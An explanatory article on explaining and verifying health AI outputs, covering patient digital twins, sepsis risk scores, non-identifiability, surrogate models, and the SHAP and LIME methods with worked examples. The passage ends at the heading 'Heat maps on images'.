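# Explaining and verifying AI outputs in health care, from risk scores to digital twins of patients

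## What is a digital twin of a patient, and what does it mean to explain or verify its output?

A digital twin of a patient is a computer model of one person, or of one of that person's organs or tumours, that takes in new data from the person over time and helps guide their care. It is also called a human digital twin, virtual human twin or digital human replica. The term emerged at NASA around 2010 for simulations that would mirror the life of an individual aircraft or spacecraft, according to the US National Academies' report *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). In medicine, the hope is that a doctor could try a drug, dose or operation on the model before trying it on the patient.

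Digital twins are among the AI systems that give clinicians and patients risk scores, image readings and written advice. Anyone who receives such an output may want to know why the system produced it and whether it is right, and answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

### What health AI systems take in and put out

Most medical AI infers a diagnosis, a risk or an outcome from a patient's record at one point in time, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026). A risk score is the clearest example. The Epic Sepsis Model, used at hundreds of US hospitals, estimates which inpatients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model's second version uses age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments,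 medication and procedures. Every 15 minutes it produces a score from 0 to 100, and clinicians get an alert when the score passes a threshold their hospital has chosen.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that that number is not an absolute probability, so a score of 40 does not mean that 40 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes another product, which turns up to 22 measurements into a probability and one of four risk categories. Anyone checking the output can compare a probability directly with how often sepsis follows, but with only a score they can check just whether sicker patients rank higher or what happens above some cut-off.

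An image classifier takes in the pixels of an X-ray, scan or tissue slide and outputs a label, usually with a number, such as "pneumonia, 0.87". A language model takes in text, such as a patient's question or a doctor's notes, and outputs text with no fixed form. One reply may contain a diagnosis, a dose and a reason for the dose, and any of them may be wrong while the others are right.

Digital twins come in three types. One type, the mechanistic model, uses explicit biological or physical relations, such as equations for blood flow. Charles Taylor, who founded the company HeartFlow, described a commercial example at the National Academies' *Gilbert W. Beebe Symposium* (2025). From a CT scan of the heart, the software reconstructs the shape of the coronary arteries, infers from that shape how the patient's circulation behaves, and solves the equations of fluid flow to calculate pressure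 and flow throughout the arteries. The key output is the pressure beyond a narrowing divided by the pressure in the aorta. According to Taylor, a ratio above 0.8 means that medication is enough, and one below 0.75 means that the patient needs a procedure to restore blood flow. Doctors otherwise measure the ratio by threading a wire into the artery. Deep-learning software helps trace the arteries from the scan, so even this model is not purely mechanistic.

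A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting many parameters to data. *Human-in-the-loop AI predictive digital twin to extend virtual precision diabetes care* describes a learned model for adults with type 2 diabetes. A neural network takes in a participant's weight, food logs, physical activity and glucose readings. A second program uses the network's predictions to search for behaviour that suits the participant's glucose and weight goals, and the participant gets the result in a daily text message. The researchers retrained the network every week on the newest data.

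A hybrid digital twin combines physical simulation with machine learning. *Realising the digital twin* (Burr, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented 58-year-old patient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Flow equations simulate blood flow through a model of the patient's heart, while machine learning uses heart tracings and blood markers to predict when the rhythm will next become irregular. The cardiologist sees a three-dimensional heart with risk scores attached and can test a change of medication on it.

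The choice between equations and data depends on what the twin is for. The National Academies committee favours building the twin around data when data are plentiful and cover the conditions of the decision, and around a mathematical model when data are thin and the twin must predict well beyond them. Treatment decisions often fall between these cases. A patient may have years of records but none from time on the drug being considered, which is one reason researchers want hybrids that combine both approaches.

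### The National Academies' definition

The committee defines a digital twin as a set of "virtual information constructs" that mimics the structure, context and behaviour of a system, takes in data from that system as it changes, can make predictions, and informs decisions. It also requires information to flow from the physical system to the model and back. In health care, a twin must therefore represent an individual patient, be updated with that patient's data, make predictions and inform decisions.

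A twin for dosing fentanyl, a strong opioid that patients can absorb through a skin patch, shows all four. It is personal because its developers set the model's parameters for one patient. It is updated with that patient's breathing rate and self-reported pain score. It predicts how much of the drug will be in the blood, which nobody measures from hour to hour. It informs a decision by recommending when to change the patch, and a person then accepts or overrides the recommendation. The committee's definition allows a human decision on the return path.

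"Updated" is the least precise of the four terms. *Healthcare Digital Twins Across Scales* (Azamfirei, Bica and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a matter of degree, requiring the gap between updates to be short relative to the decision at hand. Daily updates may be enough for managing a chronic disease but useless in intensive care.

A model that lacks one or more of the four properties may be a one-off simulation, a digital shadow or a virtual cohort rather than a digital twin. A one-off simulation represents a particular patient and may guide treatment, but nobody updates it afterwards. One research group built a model of a patient's heart from magnetic resonance images, used it to find the circuits behind a dangerous rhythm so that doctors could destroy them, and then no longer needed it. HeartFlow's product, as Taylor describes it, also produces one report from one scan, so it is closer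 to a one-off simulation than to a full twin. A digital shadow receives a stream of data from the patient but sends nothing back that could alter care. One example is an avatar that reproduces a person's movements, expression and gaze in real time. A virtual cohort is a set of simulated patients, none of whom represents an identified person. Researchers use such cohorts to study a disease or rehearse a clinical trial.

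The definition in *Hepatobiliary cancers digital twins* puts more emphasis on measurement. It calls for the model to be calibrated against repeated observations of the patient, with predictive uncertainty reported when possible. Like the National Academies' definition, it excludes static prognostic AI and cohort simulations.

*A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies, published from 2017 to 2024, whose authors said they had built or evaluated a human digital twin. Only 18 (12%) met the full definition.

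| What the researchers had built | Personal | Updated | Informs care | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised model, no decision support | yes | no | no | 56 |
| Personalised model, used for one decision | yes | no | once | 31 |
| Digital twin, with a person deciding | yes | yes | yes | 17 |
| Digital twin, acting automatically | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Digital shadow | yes | yes | no | 14 |
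| General model of human physiology | no | no | no | 15 |
| Virtual cohort | no | no | no | 15 |

The only automatic twin was a proposed implantable defibrillator that would model the wearer's heart, detect an abnormal rhythm, and compute and deliver the shock. Eight of the 18 studies concerned metabolism and described only three models between them, so there were fewer distinct twins than studies.

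The 12% figure needs careful interpretation because many of the researchers could not have followed the National Academies' definition, which was published in 2024, and Tudor and colleagues say that their sorting involved judgement. A model can also do its job without meeting the definition, as the heart model above did. Still, the count shows that readers can infer little about what researchers built from the words "digital twin" in a title. The label most often referred to a personalised model that nobody updated or used to inform a decision.

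Tudor and colleagues also searched for the phrase "verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification", three checks that the National Academies treat as essential to a trustworthy twin. They found it in two of the 149 papers. The low count mostly reflects word choice, because roughly two thirds of the studies dealt with validation or uncertainty in some way. However, both papers that used the phrase gave reasons why these checks could not yet be done rigorously.

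### Explaining and verifying, with one patient

Maria, an invented patient, has type 1 diabetes, wears a glucose sensor and has a digital twin on her phone. At 2 p.m. her glucose is 180 mg/dL, the top of the usual target range of 70 to 180. The twin predicts that it will be 120 by 4 p.m.

An explanation is an account of why the model gave 120. It might be that the insulin at lunch lowered the forecast more than the meal raised it. An explanation is post-hoc if a separate method produces it after the forecast is made, and faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computed. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with 60 grams of carbohydrate logged in place of 30, the forecast would have been 165". This describes the forecast, and by itself doesn't show what a larger lunch would have done to Maria.

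A model is interpretable if a person can read and follow its own workings, as a specialist might follow a short set of equations for insulin and glucose. Large neural networks generally are not interpretable, because their individual parameters have no meaning that a person can read. Writers use "transparency" more loosely, but its most useful sense is openness about the whole system, including which data its developers used, which version is running, who tested it and for what. Either property can exist without the other; for example, a company can disclose all of this about a model that no one can interpret.

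The National Academies follow a 2012 National Research Council report in defining the three remaining terms. Verification means checking that the software correctly solves the model's equations. If a programmer had entered minutes where the equations call for hours, Maria's twin would fail verification even if the biology was sound. In everyday speech, "verifying an output" has the broader meaning of checking whether it is right. Validation means testing how well the model's predictions match the real world for an intended use. Engineers call the exact question, population and decision the context of use, and validating a twin for adults at rest does not validate it for children or marathon runners. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off a prediction may be and how much each source contributes. Maria can relax if her forecast is 120 give or take 10, but a forecast of 120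 give or take 60 includes a dangerous low.

Suppose Maria goes for a brisk walk at half past two, which the twin has no record of, and her glucose is 65 at four. The forecast of 120 was wrong, but the explanation still correctly describes how the model reached it. If Maria followed the forecast and skipped a snack because the explanation sounded sensible, that would be over-reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. The next day a neural network forecasts 130 and the sensor reads 131, so the prediction is accurate even though nobody can explain how the network reached it.

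Validating a model takes many cases, and a result from one hospital may not hold at another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports on the Epic model across 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The researchers measured how often the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. However, the model raised many alerts, few of which were correct, and its performance varied considerably between institutions. Whether it works well enough depends on whether a hospital wants to rank its patients by risk or wants alerts that its staff can trust.

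### What will happen, and what would happen under another treatment

At two o'clock Maria may also ask the twin what would happen if she took two more units of insulin now. UVA School of Medicine's *Center for Diabetes Technology Researchers Highlight Human-Machine Collaboration for Diabetes Management* describes a six-month trial in which 72 people with type 1 diabetes could try such scenarios on personal glucose twins before acting. If the patient doesn't take the treatment she asked about, the question concerns a counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under a treatment the patient did not receive.

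Let Y be her glucose at four o'clock, A the dose, and X all the data the model has at two o'clock. A forecasting model estimates E[Y | X = x, A = a], the average glucose on similar past occasions when the person took dose a. Answering the treatment question requires E[Y(a) | X = x], the average glucose if someone set the dose to a on all such occasions. The two agree only if there is no confounding, meaning that once X is known, nothing else that affects glucose also affected the choice of dose.

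In a simplified example, Maria takes extra insulin whenever her glucose is at 250, and two hours later it is at 180. When it is at 120, she takes none and it stays there. A model given only doses and later readings would link insulin with 180 and no insulin with 120, as though the dose had raised her glucose by 60. The dose actually lowered it by 70, if it would otherwise have stayed at 250. Giving the model her starting glucose fixes this case, but doesn't help when she takes insulin for a snack she never logs.

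Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, found the problem in real records. They trained neural networks separately for each of 25 people with type 1 diabetes, in two cohorts, to predict glucose five minutes ahead, and fed the predictions back in to forecast further ahead. At 60 and 120 minutes, every network had a larger error than a rule that simply repeats the last reading and so cannot respond to insulin. The researchers then raised the insulin input in steps, from 2 to 15 units. Networks trained with a penalty for responding in the wrong direction correctly predicted lower glucose, while those trained without it predicted higher glucose. The penalised networks were also less accurate five minutes ahead than the plainest network, so anyone choosing a twin by that error alone would have rejected them.

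The study is limited because a response in the right direction may still be the wrong size, and the researchers do not extend the finding about the repeated reading to models that forecast two hours ahead in one step. The distinction does not depend on this study. Fan and colleagues separate forecasting a patient's course, simulating that course under a given treatment, and comparing treatments, and they warn against taking any of these abilities as proof of another. A model can accept a treatment as an input and produce a smooth, plausible curve that does not show what the treatment would cause. Azamfirei and colleagues write that the assumptions that would justify a causal reading are seldom stated.

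Maria can test a forecast by waiting until four o'clock, but a twin's comparison of two treatments cannot be fully checked this way. Burr and colleagues imagine a 42-year-old woman with early breast cancer who must choose between chemotherapy and a targeted drug, and whose twin simulates both. She will receive only one, and no later scan or blood test will show how the other would have gone. An explanation cannot supply that missing result, because it can describe the model accurately even when the model is wrong about the patient. If a network has the wrong sign for insulin, for example, a faithful explanation could report that insulin raised the glucose forecast, even though insulin does not raise the patient's glucose.

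## Why can neither clinicians nor engineers see how a complex health model reached its answer?

Maria cannot see how her digital twin arrived at a forecast of 120, and the people who built it may not be able to either. Clinicians and patients mostly lack the access and time to inspect the model. Engineers can inspect all of it but may still not find a reason that a person could follow.

### Clinicians and engineers

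Clinicians usually see only a model's output. A doctor on a ward round has a few minutes per patient, has rarely studied the mathematics behind the model, and often uses a commercial product whose inner workings the company keeps secret. An engineer with time, mathematical training and the source code is better placed to understand the model, but by less than one might expect.

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the answer to the next layer. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts all of them slightly to reduce the error on past records. A large network has millions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually. An engineer can print them all and recompute the output exactly, but no step in the calculation is a statement like "the kidneys are failing". *Explainability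 in Digital Twins* (Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar, 2025) describes such networks as opaque even to their developers.

*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin for intensive care patients, built by training a network on 140,473 stays. Every hour, the network takes the patient's record so far, with 161 channels of vital signs, laboratory values and treatments, and compresses it into 64 numbers. It uses these numbers to forecast what will happen next. The researchers did not design any of the 64 to stand for kidney function or blood volume. They also trained five copies of the network that differed only in their random seed, and nothing in the training makes the tenth number in one copy mean the same as the tenth in another.

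The forecasts improved as more hours of data came in, but the researchers could not tell why from the weights, so they had to experiment on their own network. In one test they froze the new hours at old values, and in another they swapped in hours from a similar patient. Both changes made the forecasts worse, so the improvement depended on the patient's own measurements. The tests could not show that the network used anything beyond the latest reading of the vital sign it was forecasting.

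Simulations can be hard to follow too, even though engineers write their rules down. Mahmoud and Lazarova-Molnar, whose review covers digital twins in many industries, say each component of a simulation is transparent in principle. But once many rules interact, some of them conditional and some involving chance, even experts struggle to trace how an input led to an output. They add that developers, people checking a system's reliability, its users and those affected by its decisions need different explanations. For example, a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor can't use the trace of 10,000 simulation steps that may help an engineer find a bug.

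### Hidden states, few measurements and noise

A twin also has to reason about things that nobody can observe. *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* (2026), a review, sets this out in two equations. Let x be the patient's true condition, u the treatments and tests, and y what clinicians measure. Then

y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), ε(t)) and x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), η(t)),

where ε is measurement noise and η covers chance and whatever the model leaves out. The twin has to work backwards from the measurements to the condition, and the best it can produce is a probability for each possible condition. If its explanation is "the heart muscle has weakened", that weakening is itself an estimate, and there may be no test that would confirm it.

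Snijders, Rutten and colleagues (2026), in *A Real‐Time Digital Twin for Human Cardiovascular Applications*, built a twin that estimates how strongly the heart's main pumping chamber contracts. It adjusts its estimate to reduce the gap between the simulated and measured pressure in the chamber. The researchers ran it on 25 recordings from 13 patients with a narrowed aortic valve, made while doctors gave rising doses of a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Nobody knew the true contraction strength, so the researchers compared the estimate with the fastest rate at which pressure rises in the chamber, which doctors use as a stand-in. The two correlated strongly in 16 recordings. In the worst one, the correlation was −0.66, so the estimate tended to fall as the stand-in rose. Either measure may have been wrong there, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings. The researchers had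 not fitted the rest of the model to each patient, which could explain some of the mismatch.

Hospital records also have many gaps. In a sample of 400 stays, Li and colleagues found that the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%. What staff measure, and when, depends on hospital routine and on how ill the patient seems. A digital twin may therefore revise its estimate of kidney function without any new kidney measurement.

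Noise makes the problem worse. Snijders and colleagues simulated a heart with a contraction strength of exactly 0.8 and calculated which values fit the pressure data at 95% confidence. Without noise, the range was 0.77 to 0.86. With noise equal to 10% of peak pressure it was 0.41 to 1.32, with 20% it was 0.28 to 2.13, and with 50% it had no upper limit. The researchers put the lowest strength compatible with life at about 0.3, and expect values above 1.5 only in trained athletes or patients on heart-strengthening drugs. At 20% noise, the data therefore fit both a failing heart and an athlete's. Yet the twin's own interval at that noise level was 0.792 to 0.804. Its estimate happened to be close to the truth, but the researchers consider the wider intervals more accurate and the twin possibly overconfident. A doctor who saw only the twin's interval could not tell that the data fit a much wider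 range.

### Two twins that fit the same patient

Even perfect measurements may not show which digital twin correctly represents a patient. Suppose that average blood pressure equals blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels, and that a patient's pressure is 90. Twin A has a flow of 5 and a resistance of 18. Twin B has a flow of 4 and a resistance of 22.5. Both match the patient's pressure exactly.

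The doctor is considering two treatments to raise the pressure. Fluids given through a vein add 1 to flow, and a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, adds 5 to resistance.

| | Now | With fluids | With the vasopressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin A | 5 × 18 = 90 | 6 × 18 = 108 | 5 × 23 = 115 |
| Twin B | 4 × 22.5 = 90 | 5 × 22.5 = 112.5 | 4 × 27.5 = 110 |

Twin A's output supports giving the drug, while twin B's supports giving fluids. This example is an illustration and is not meant to guide patient care, since real treatments change flow and resistance together and higher pressure is not always better.

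The problem, called non-identifiability, is that more than one set of parameter values fits the data. Here any flow and resistance whose product is 90 will fit. If the flow is Q, the drug raises pressure by 5Q and fluids raise it by 90/Q, so the drug raises it more whenever Q is above the square root of 18, or about 4.2. One measurement of flow would settle which treatment raises pressure more, whereas a thousand more pressure readings would only give a more exact value for the product.

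Saxton, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of experimental designs & system sloppiness on the personalisation process*, distinguish two versions of the problem. A model lacks structural identifiability if even unlimited, noise-free data of a given kind could not determine its parameters, as with the pressure readings in the example. It lacks practical identifiability if the data would be sufficient in principle but are too noisy or too sparse. If the doctor gives the fluids and watches the pressure, a reading of 108 would point to twin A and 112.5 to twin B, which solves the structural problem. But if readings vary by 5 either way, the practical problem remains.

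Each twin is a single multiplication that is easy to check. If the doctor asks why twin A recommends the drug, the complete answer is that it sets the patient's flow to 5, a value nobody measured. A mechanistic model with readable equations can still be opaque about one patient, because the equations don't show whether the numbers in them are correct for that patient.

The same thing happens with real patients and larger models. *Accelerating cardiovascular digital twin creation using precomputed virtual populations as Bayesian priors* (Shelly, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the circulation with 23 unknown parameters. It works like an electrical circuit, with pressure as voltage and blood flow as current. The researchers fitted it to 17 intensive care patients who had just had liver transplants, with six measurements for each. When they fitted it to four of the patients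 using those measurements alone, the model matched the measurements but gave physiologically implausible values for quantities that staff had not measured, including the share of its blood that the left side of the heart pumps out with each beat.

Shelly and colleagues addressed this by starting with a large collection of simulated healthy people and giving more weight to those who resembled the patient. The average error on the measured values was then under 3%, and the unmeasured values stayed within a plausible range. Each patient's twin became a weighted collection of possible circulations rather than a single one, which shows the uncertainty. But the missing information now comes from other people, and they acknowledge that this pulls each twin towards the average. An explanation of why the twin gives a certain value may therefore be partly about the patient and partly about healthy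 volunteers. They checked only the fit, and did not test whether the twins could predict later measurements or responses to treatment.

More data help pin down a model's parameters, though not always. *From biaxial tests to cardiac digital twins* describes how several combinations of muscle properties can reproduce the same pressure and volume in a heart chamber, and how stretching tissue samples narrows the choice. Doctors can't routinely cut such samples from a living heart. *CardioFit* (2025), which introduces a tool for fitting models of heart cells, reports that even fitting a model to data generated by that same model can return different parameter values on repeated attempts. Adding data from more heart rates reduced the spread for 18 of the 27 parameters in the largest model, but some parameters became no easier to determine.

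### From ion channels to the whole heart

Many digital twins combine several models, each at a different scale. *Building Digital Twins of Different Human Organs for Personalized Healthcare* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart twin in which equations for the channels that let charged particles in and out of a cell feed into equations for the electrical wave that crosses the muscle. The wave sets off contraction, which drives blood flow. An engineer can read the equations for each step, but doctors mostly measure at the far end of the chain, for example with electrodes on the skin.

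Any one result can therefore have several possible causes. An unusual ECG, for example, might come from the cells, the direction of the muscle fibres or the heart's electrical conduction system. *From bits to bedside* lists these among the properties that a heart twin needs, and observes that none of the key properties can be fully determined for a patient. Lwele and Chikweto (2026) note in *Cardiovascular Digital Twins from Physics Based to Data Driven Approaches* that joining the scales lets a twin reproduce things that no single scale explains, such as how a dangerous rhythm starts, but makes the parameters harder to identify.

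Developers often make fitting manageable by personalising fewer parameters. Saxton and colleagues cite a heart model with 117 parameters, running from cell to organ. Another team narrowed these to 45 that could be fitted to a patient. The other 72 are not specific to the patient, but a user would not learn this from a three-dimensional picture of the patient's own heart.

### Fast substitutes for slow simulations

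Detailed simulations are slow, and fitting even a simple one to a patient can require thousands of runs. Shelly and colleagues needed at least 12 hours per patient to fit their circuit-like model from scratch. Using a stored collection of simulations cut this to under two seconds, but a more common approach is to train a neural network, which engineers call a surrogate, to imitate the simulation.

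Once a surrogate is in place, a network produces the number on the screen, and the original equations explain that number only as far as the network imitates them accurately. *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* warns that a surrogate can be accurate on average but unreliable in the cases where a decision is hardest, and that developers rarely account for its error in the final recommendation. Suppose a surrogate estimates the coronary pressure ratio that HeartFlow's software calculates, with a typical error of 0.01 but an error of 0.07 for a few unusual arteries. A patient whose true ratio is 0.81 needs only medication, but the surrogate could report 0.74, which would indicate a procedure.

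Physics-informed neural networks, which developers train with a penalty for breaking physical equations, have a known weakness with unusual anatomy. Lyu and colleagues explain that a standard network of this kind learns the shape of only one organ, and that retraining it for every patient is impractical. Newer methods can work across different shapes, and one has predicted the spread of electrical signals in thousands of digital twins of hearts without retraining.

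Other hybrids keep the equations and add a learned correction for what the equations miss. Cao (2026), in *Where the Data End and the Mechanism Begins*, simulated patients taking a class of weight-loss drugs and built four twins around a model of energy balance. The twins' estimates of average weight loss under a treatment plan differed by up to 0.66 percentage points, or about two thirds of a kilogram for people who started at 100 kg. A statistical correction cut the gap to 0.03 percentage points, but it works only where the records include comparable patients who followed the plan. Without such records, the estimate depends on the equations and on how the learned part happens to behave. Cao points out that both kinds of estimate look identical in the output, so a clinician cannot tell which are supported by data and which are extrapolations.

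### A model that keeps changing

Updating is part of what makes a model a digital twin, but it also makes the model harder to understand, to a degree that depends on what the updates change.

In ICare-DT, the network's weights stay the same while the patient's record grows every hour. If the forecast differs from yesterday's, the cause must be in the new data, and an engineer can rerun both versions of the record to find it. The diabetes twin described earlier is retrained weekly, which changes its weights too, so identical meals and glucose readings could produce different advice in March and in April. A test of the March network does not automatically apply to the April one. A clinician's experience with the twin can also become outdated. One who has learned that it reads too high after large meals may keep subtracting a little after retraining has removed the error.

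Mechanistic twins also involve hidden choices, even though their equations stay the same and only the parameter values change. Snijders and colleagues found that after running for a while, their twin settled on a value and stopped responding to real changes in the heart. They solved this by resetting its uncertainty every ten seconds and ignoring the first five seconds after each reset. The estimate a doctor sees therefore depends partly on a timing rule unrelated to the patient.

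Care also affects the updates. Staff monitor and treat patients more intensively when they deteriorate, so a twin that learns from the resulting data may learn the ward's monitoring and treatment patterns as well as the patient's physiology. This is a form of the confounding that makes treatment effects hard to learn. *AI-Enabled Digital Twins in Healthcare* considers it a problem even for heart twins, for which data are plentiful. A change in a twin's output can therefore reflect a change in the patient, in the model or in how often staff took blood samples.

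Fan and colleagues conclude that digital twins need version control and repeated validation as the patient changes. To explain a recommendation from last month, an engineer would need the weights and parameter values in use at the time, any rules for updating them, and the patient's record as it stood before later results and corrections. Without these, the engineer can only explain what today's model would have recommended.

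## How do the methods for explaining a single prediction work?

Most methods for explaining a single prediction run the model again with some of the patient's inputs changed or removed. They record how the output changes and summarise the results in a chart, a coloured image or a sentence. To do this, an engineer needs the patient's record and the right version of the model. The methods are post-hoc, which means developers can apply them to a finished model.

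In an invented example, a hospital patient has low blood pressure and a high level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. A model puts the patient's risk of sepsis at 40%. It gives 10% for a typical patient, 20% for one who differs only in having high lactate, and 16% for one who differs only in having low blood pressure. A doctor might ask how much of the 30-point rise over the typical patient's risk comes from the lactate.

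### Shapley values and SHAP

How much each input contributes depends on which is added first. Starting from 10%, adding the high lactate raises the risk by 10 points, and then adding the low pressure raises it by another 20. In the opposite order, the pressure adds 6 points and the lactate adds 24. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. Lactate gets (10 + 24)/2 = 17 points and pressure gets (6 + 20)/2 = 13, which add up to the 30-point rise.

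The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had earned them together. For any number of inputs, the formula is

φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

F is the full set of inputs, S is any group of inputs without input i, and v(S) is the model's output given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in output when input i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, the fraction is always ½, so lactate gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 24 = 17.

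In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based a general explanation method, SHAP, on this formula. They proved that among explanations that add up one share per input, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group as before.

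Few hospital models can run with the lactate field empty, so calculating v(S) requires substituting values for any missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee average the prediction over the values that the missing inputs might have had. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) replaces them with the values expected of an average healthy patient. The choice affects the result. If the reference patient had the same high lactate level, lactate's share would be zero, however much it mattered to the model.

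An exact calculation also takes a lot of computing, because the number of groups doubles with each added input. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses 22 measurements, has about 4.2 million groups. Software therefore usually estimates the values from a sample of groups, or uses shortcuts that suit a particular type of model.

Clinicians often see the result as a waterfall plot, in which coloured bars lead step by step from the base value to the patient's prediction. *Development and multi-database validation of machine learning models for 28-day mortality prediction* shows one for an intensive care patient with lung disease. The base value is a 23% risk of death and the patient's prediction is 8.6%. The absence of acute kidney injury and an age of 65 are among the inputs that lower the prediction, while a heart rate of 103 and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL raise it. Klemovitch (2024) reported in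 the trade press that the ImmunoScore's display similarly shows how each of the patient's measurements contributed to the score. The consultancy Innolitics lists SHAP values among the outputs that the manufacturer tested for reproducibility.

Readers need to check the units, because some plots use log-odds, a scale on which equal steps do not mean equal changes in risk. A contribution of +1 raises a 10% risk to 23%, but a 50% risk to 73%. *Predicting Mortality in Intensive Care Unit Patients With Allergic Bronchopulmonary Aspergillosis* describes the final number on its plot as both a probability and log-odds, which would leave a doctor unsure how to read the bars.

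### What lactate's 17 points do not show

If an engineer reruns the model with normal lactate and everything else unchanged, the output falls from 40% to 16%, a drop of 24 points rather than the 17 attributed to lactate. The 17 is an average that includes a case in which blood pressure is normal, and this patient's is low. It therefore doesn't show how much lowering the lactate would change the model's output, let alone the patient's risk.

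It is more seriously wrong as a statement about the patient. High lactate is often a sign of serious illness, and a treatment that cleared it from the blood without treating the infection could leave the patient just as ill. *Personalized sepsis mortality prediction* reports a SHAP ranking for intensive care patients with sepsis, with mechanical ventilation first and vasopressors second. Doctors give both to the sickest patients, so a model can use them as signs of danger. No doctor would conclude from this ranking that withdrawing ventilation saves lives, but it is easier to mistake a sign of danger for its cause when the sign is a blood test result.

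An input can even get a contribution when it has no connection with the disease. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus or minus some noise. After 20 grams of carbohydrate, a healthy person would read about 93 and a person with diabetes about 133, so a reading of 130 points to diabetes. After 110 grams, a healthy person would read about 129, so the same reading does not point to diabetes. High carbohydrate intake therefore lowers the predicted chance of diabetes and gets a negative Shapley value, although a large breakfast only explains the high reading and does not protect against the disease. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that removes this effect, but it requires knowing which variables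 cause which, and data alone generally cannot establish that.

Shapley values also hide how inputs work together. In the sepsis example, high lactate alone adds 10 points and low blood pressure alone adds 6, so 14 of the 30 points appear only when both are present. The formula splits those 14 points equally between the two inputs, which is a convention and not a finding about the body. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) tests this convention on a heart disease model built from 303 patients' records. Cholesterol, peak heart rate and a change in the heart tracing during exercise had a small joint effect, and an equal split credited each with +0.0034. A method that tracks how the prediction changes as the inputs move gradually from one set of values to the other gave cholesterol −0.0044, meaning that it weakened the joint effect. The paper warns that the wrong sign could misdirect treatment, although neither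 figure shows what lowering a patient's cholesterol would do.

A Shapley value of zero is just as easy to misread. If an input adds 5 points when it comes first and subtracts 5 when it comes second, its Shapley value is zero even though the model uses it both times. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that a zero does not imply zero contribution, and that its meaning depends on how v(S) is defined.

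Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, consider a doctor who sees a SHAP value of −0.22 for the age of a 43-year-old with possible heart disease. The doctor can't safely assume that similar patients have similar values, or that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one example, SHAP values for age appear to rise with age in a plot of many patients, but the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised one patient's age and held everything else fixed. The plot leaves out the SHAP values of the other inputs, which also depend on age. The doctor's assumptions are safe only if the model is additive, meaning that each input makes its own separate contribution to a sum. Günther and colleagues suggest that companies supply a card with each explanation, showing how much the prediction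 changes when one input changes among similar patients.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took a different approach, called LIME. A model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but behave simply for patients who closely resemble the one in question. LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum, g, to the model's outputs, f, by minimising

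Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where z is an altered copy and π(z) is its weight. The user sets a limit on how many inputs the sum may contain, so that the result is short enough to read.

The sepsis example has only four possible copies, with predictions of 40%, 20%, 16% and 10%. Suppose the patient's own record has a weight of 1, each copy with one change has a weight of ½, and the copy with both changes has a weight of ¼. The best-fitting sum then starts at about 4% and adds 19 points for lactate and 15 for blood pressure, for a total of 38%. SHAP gave 17 and 13 points for the same patient and model. Both pairs are calculated correctly, but they differ because LIME finds the best fit near the patient and may miss the actual prediction slightly, whereas SHAP must start at the baseline and end exactly at the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the LIME procedure produces Shapley values with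 one particular set of weights, but not with LIME's usual weights.

LIME displays its result as a short list of inputs, with bars showing whether each one counts for or against the prediction. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For a doctor's notes, LIME deletes words instead of changing measurements, and for an image it greys out patches.

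Such lists can help engineers find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number was closely related to the diagnosis. A model trained on that dataset could score well in tests and fail on new patients. Engineers would not see the problem from the predictions alone, but they would see it at once if the list showed the identification number as the main reason for a diagnosis.

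### Heat maps on images

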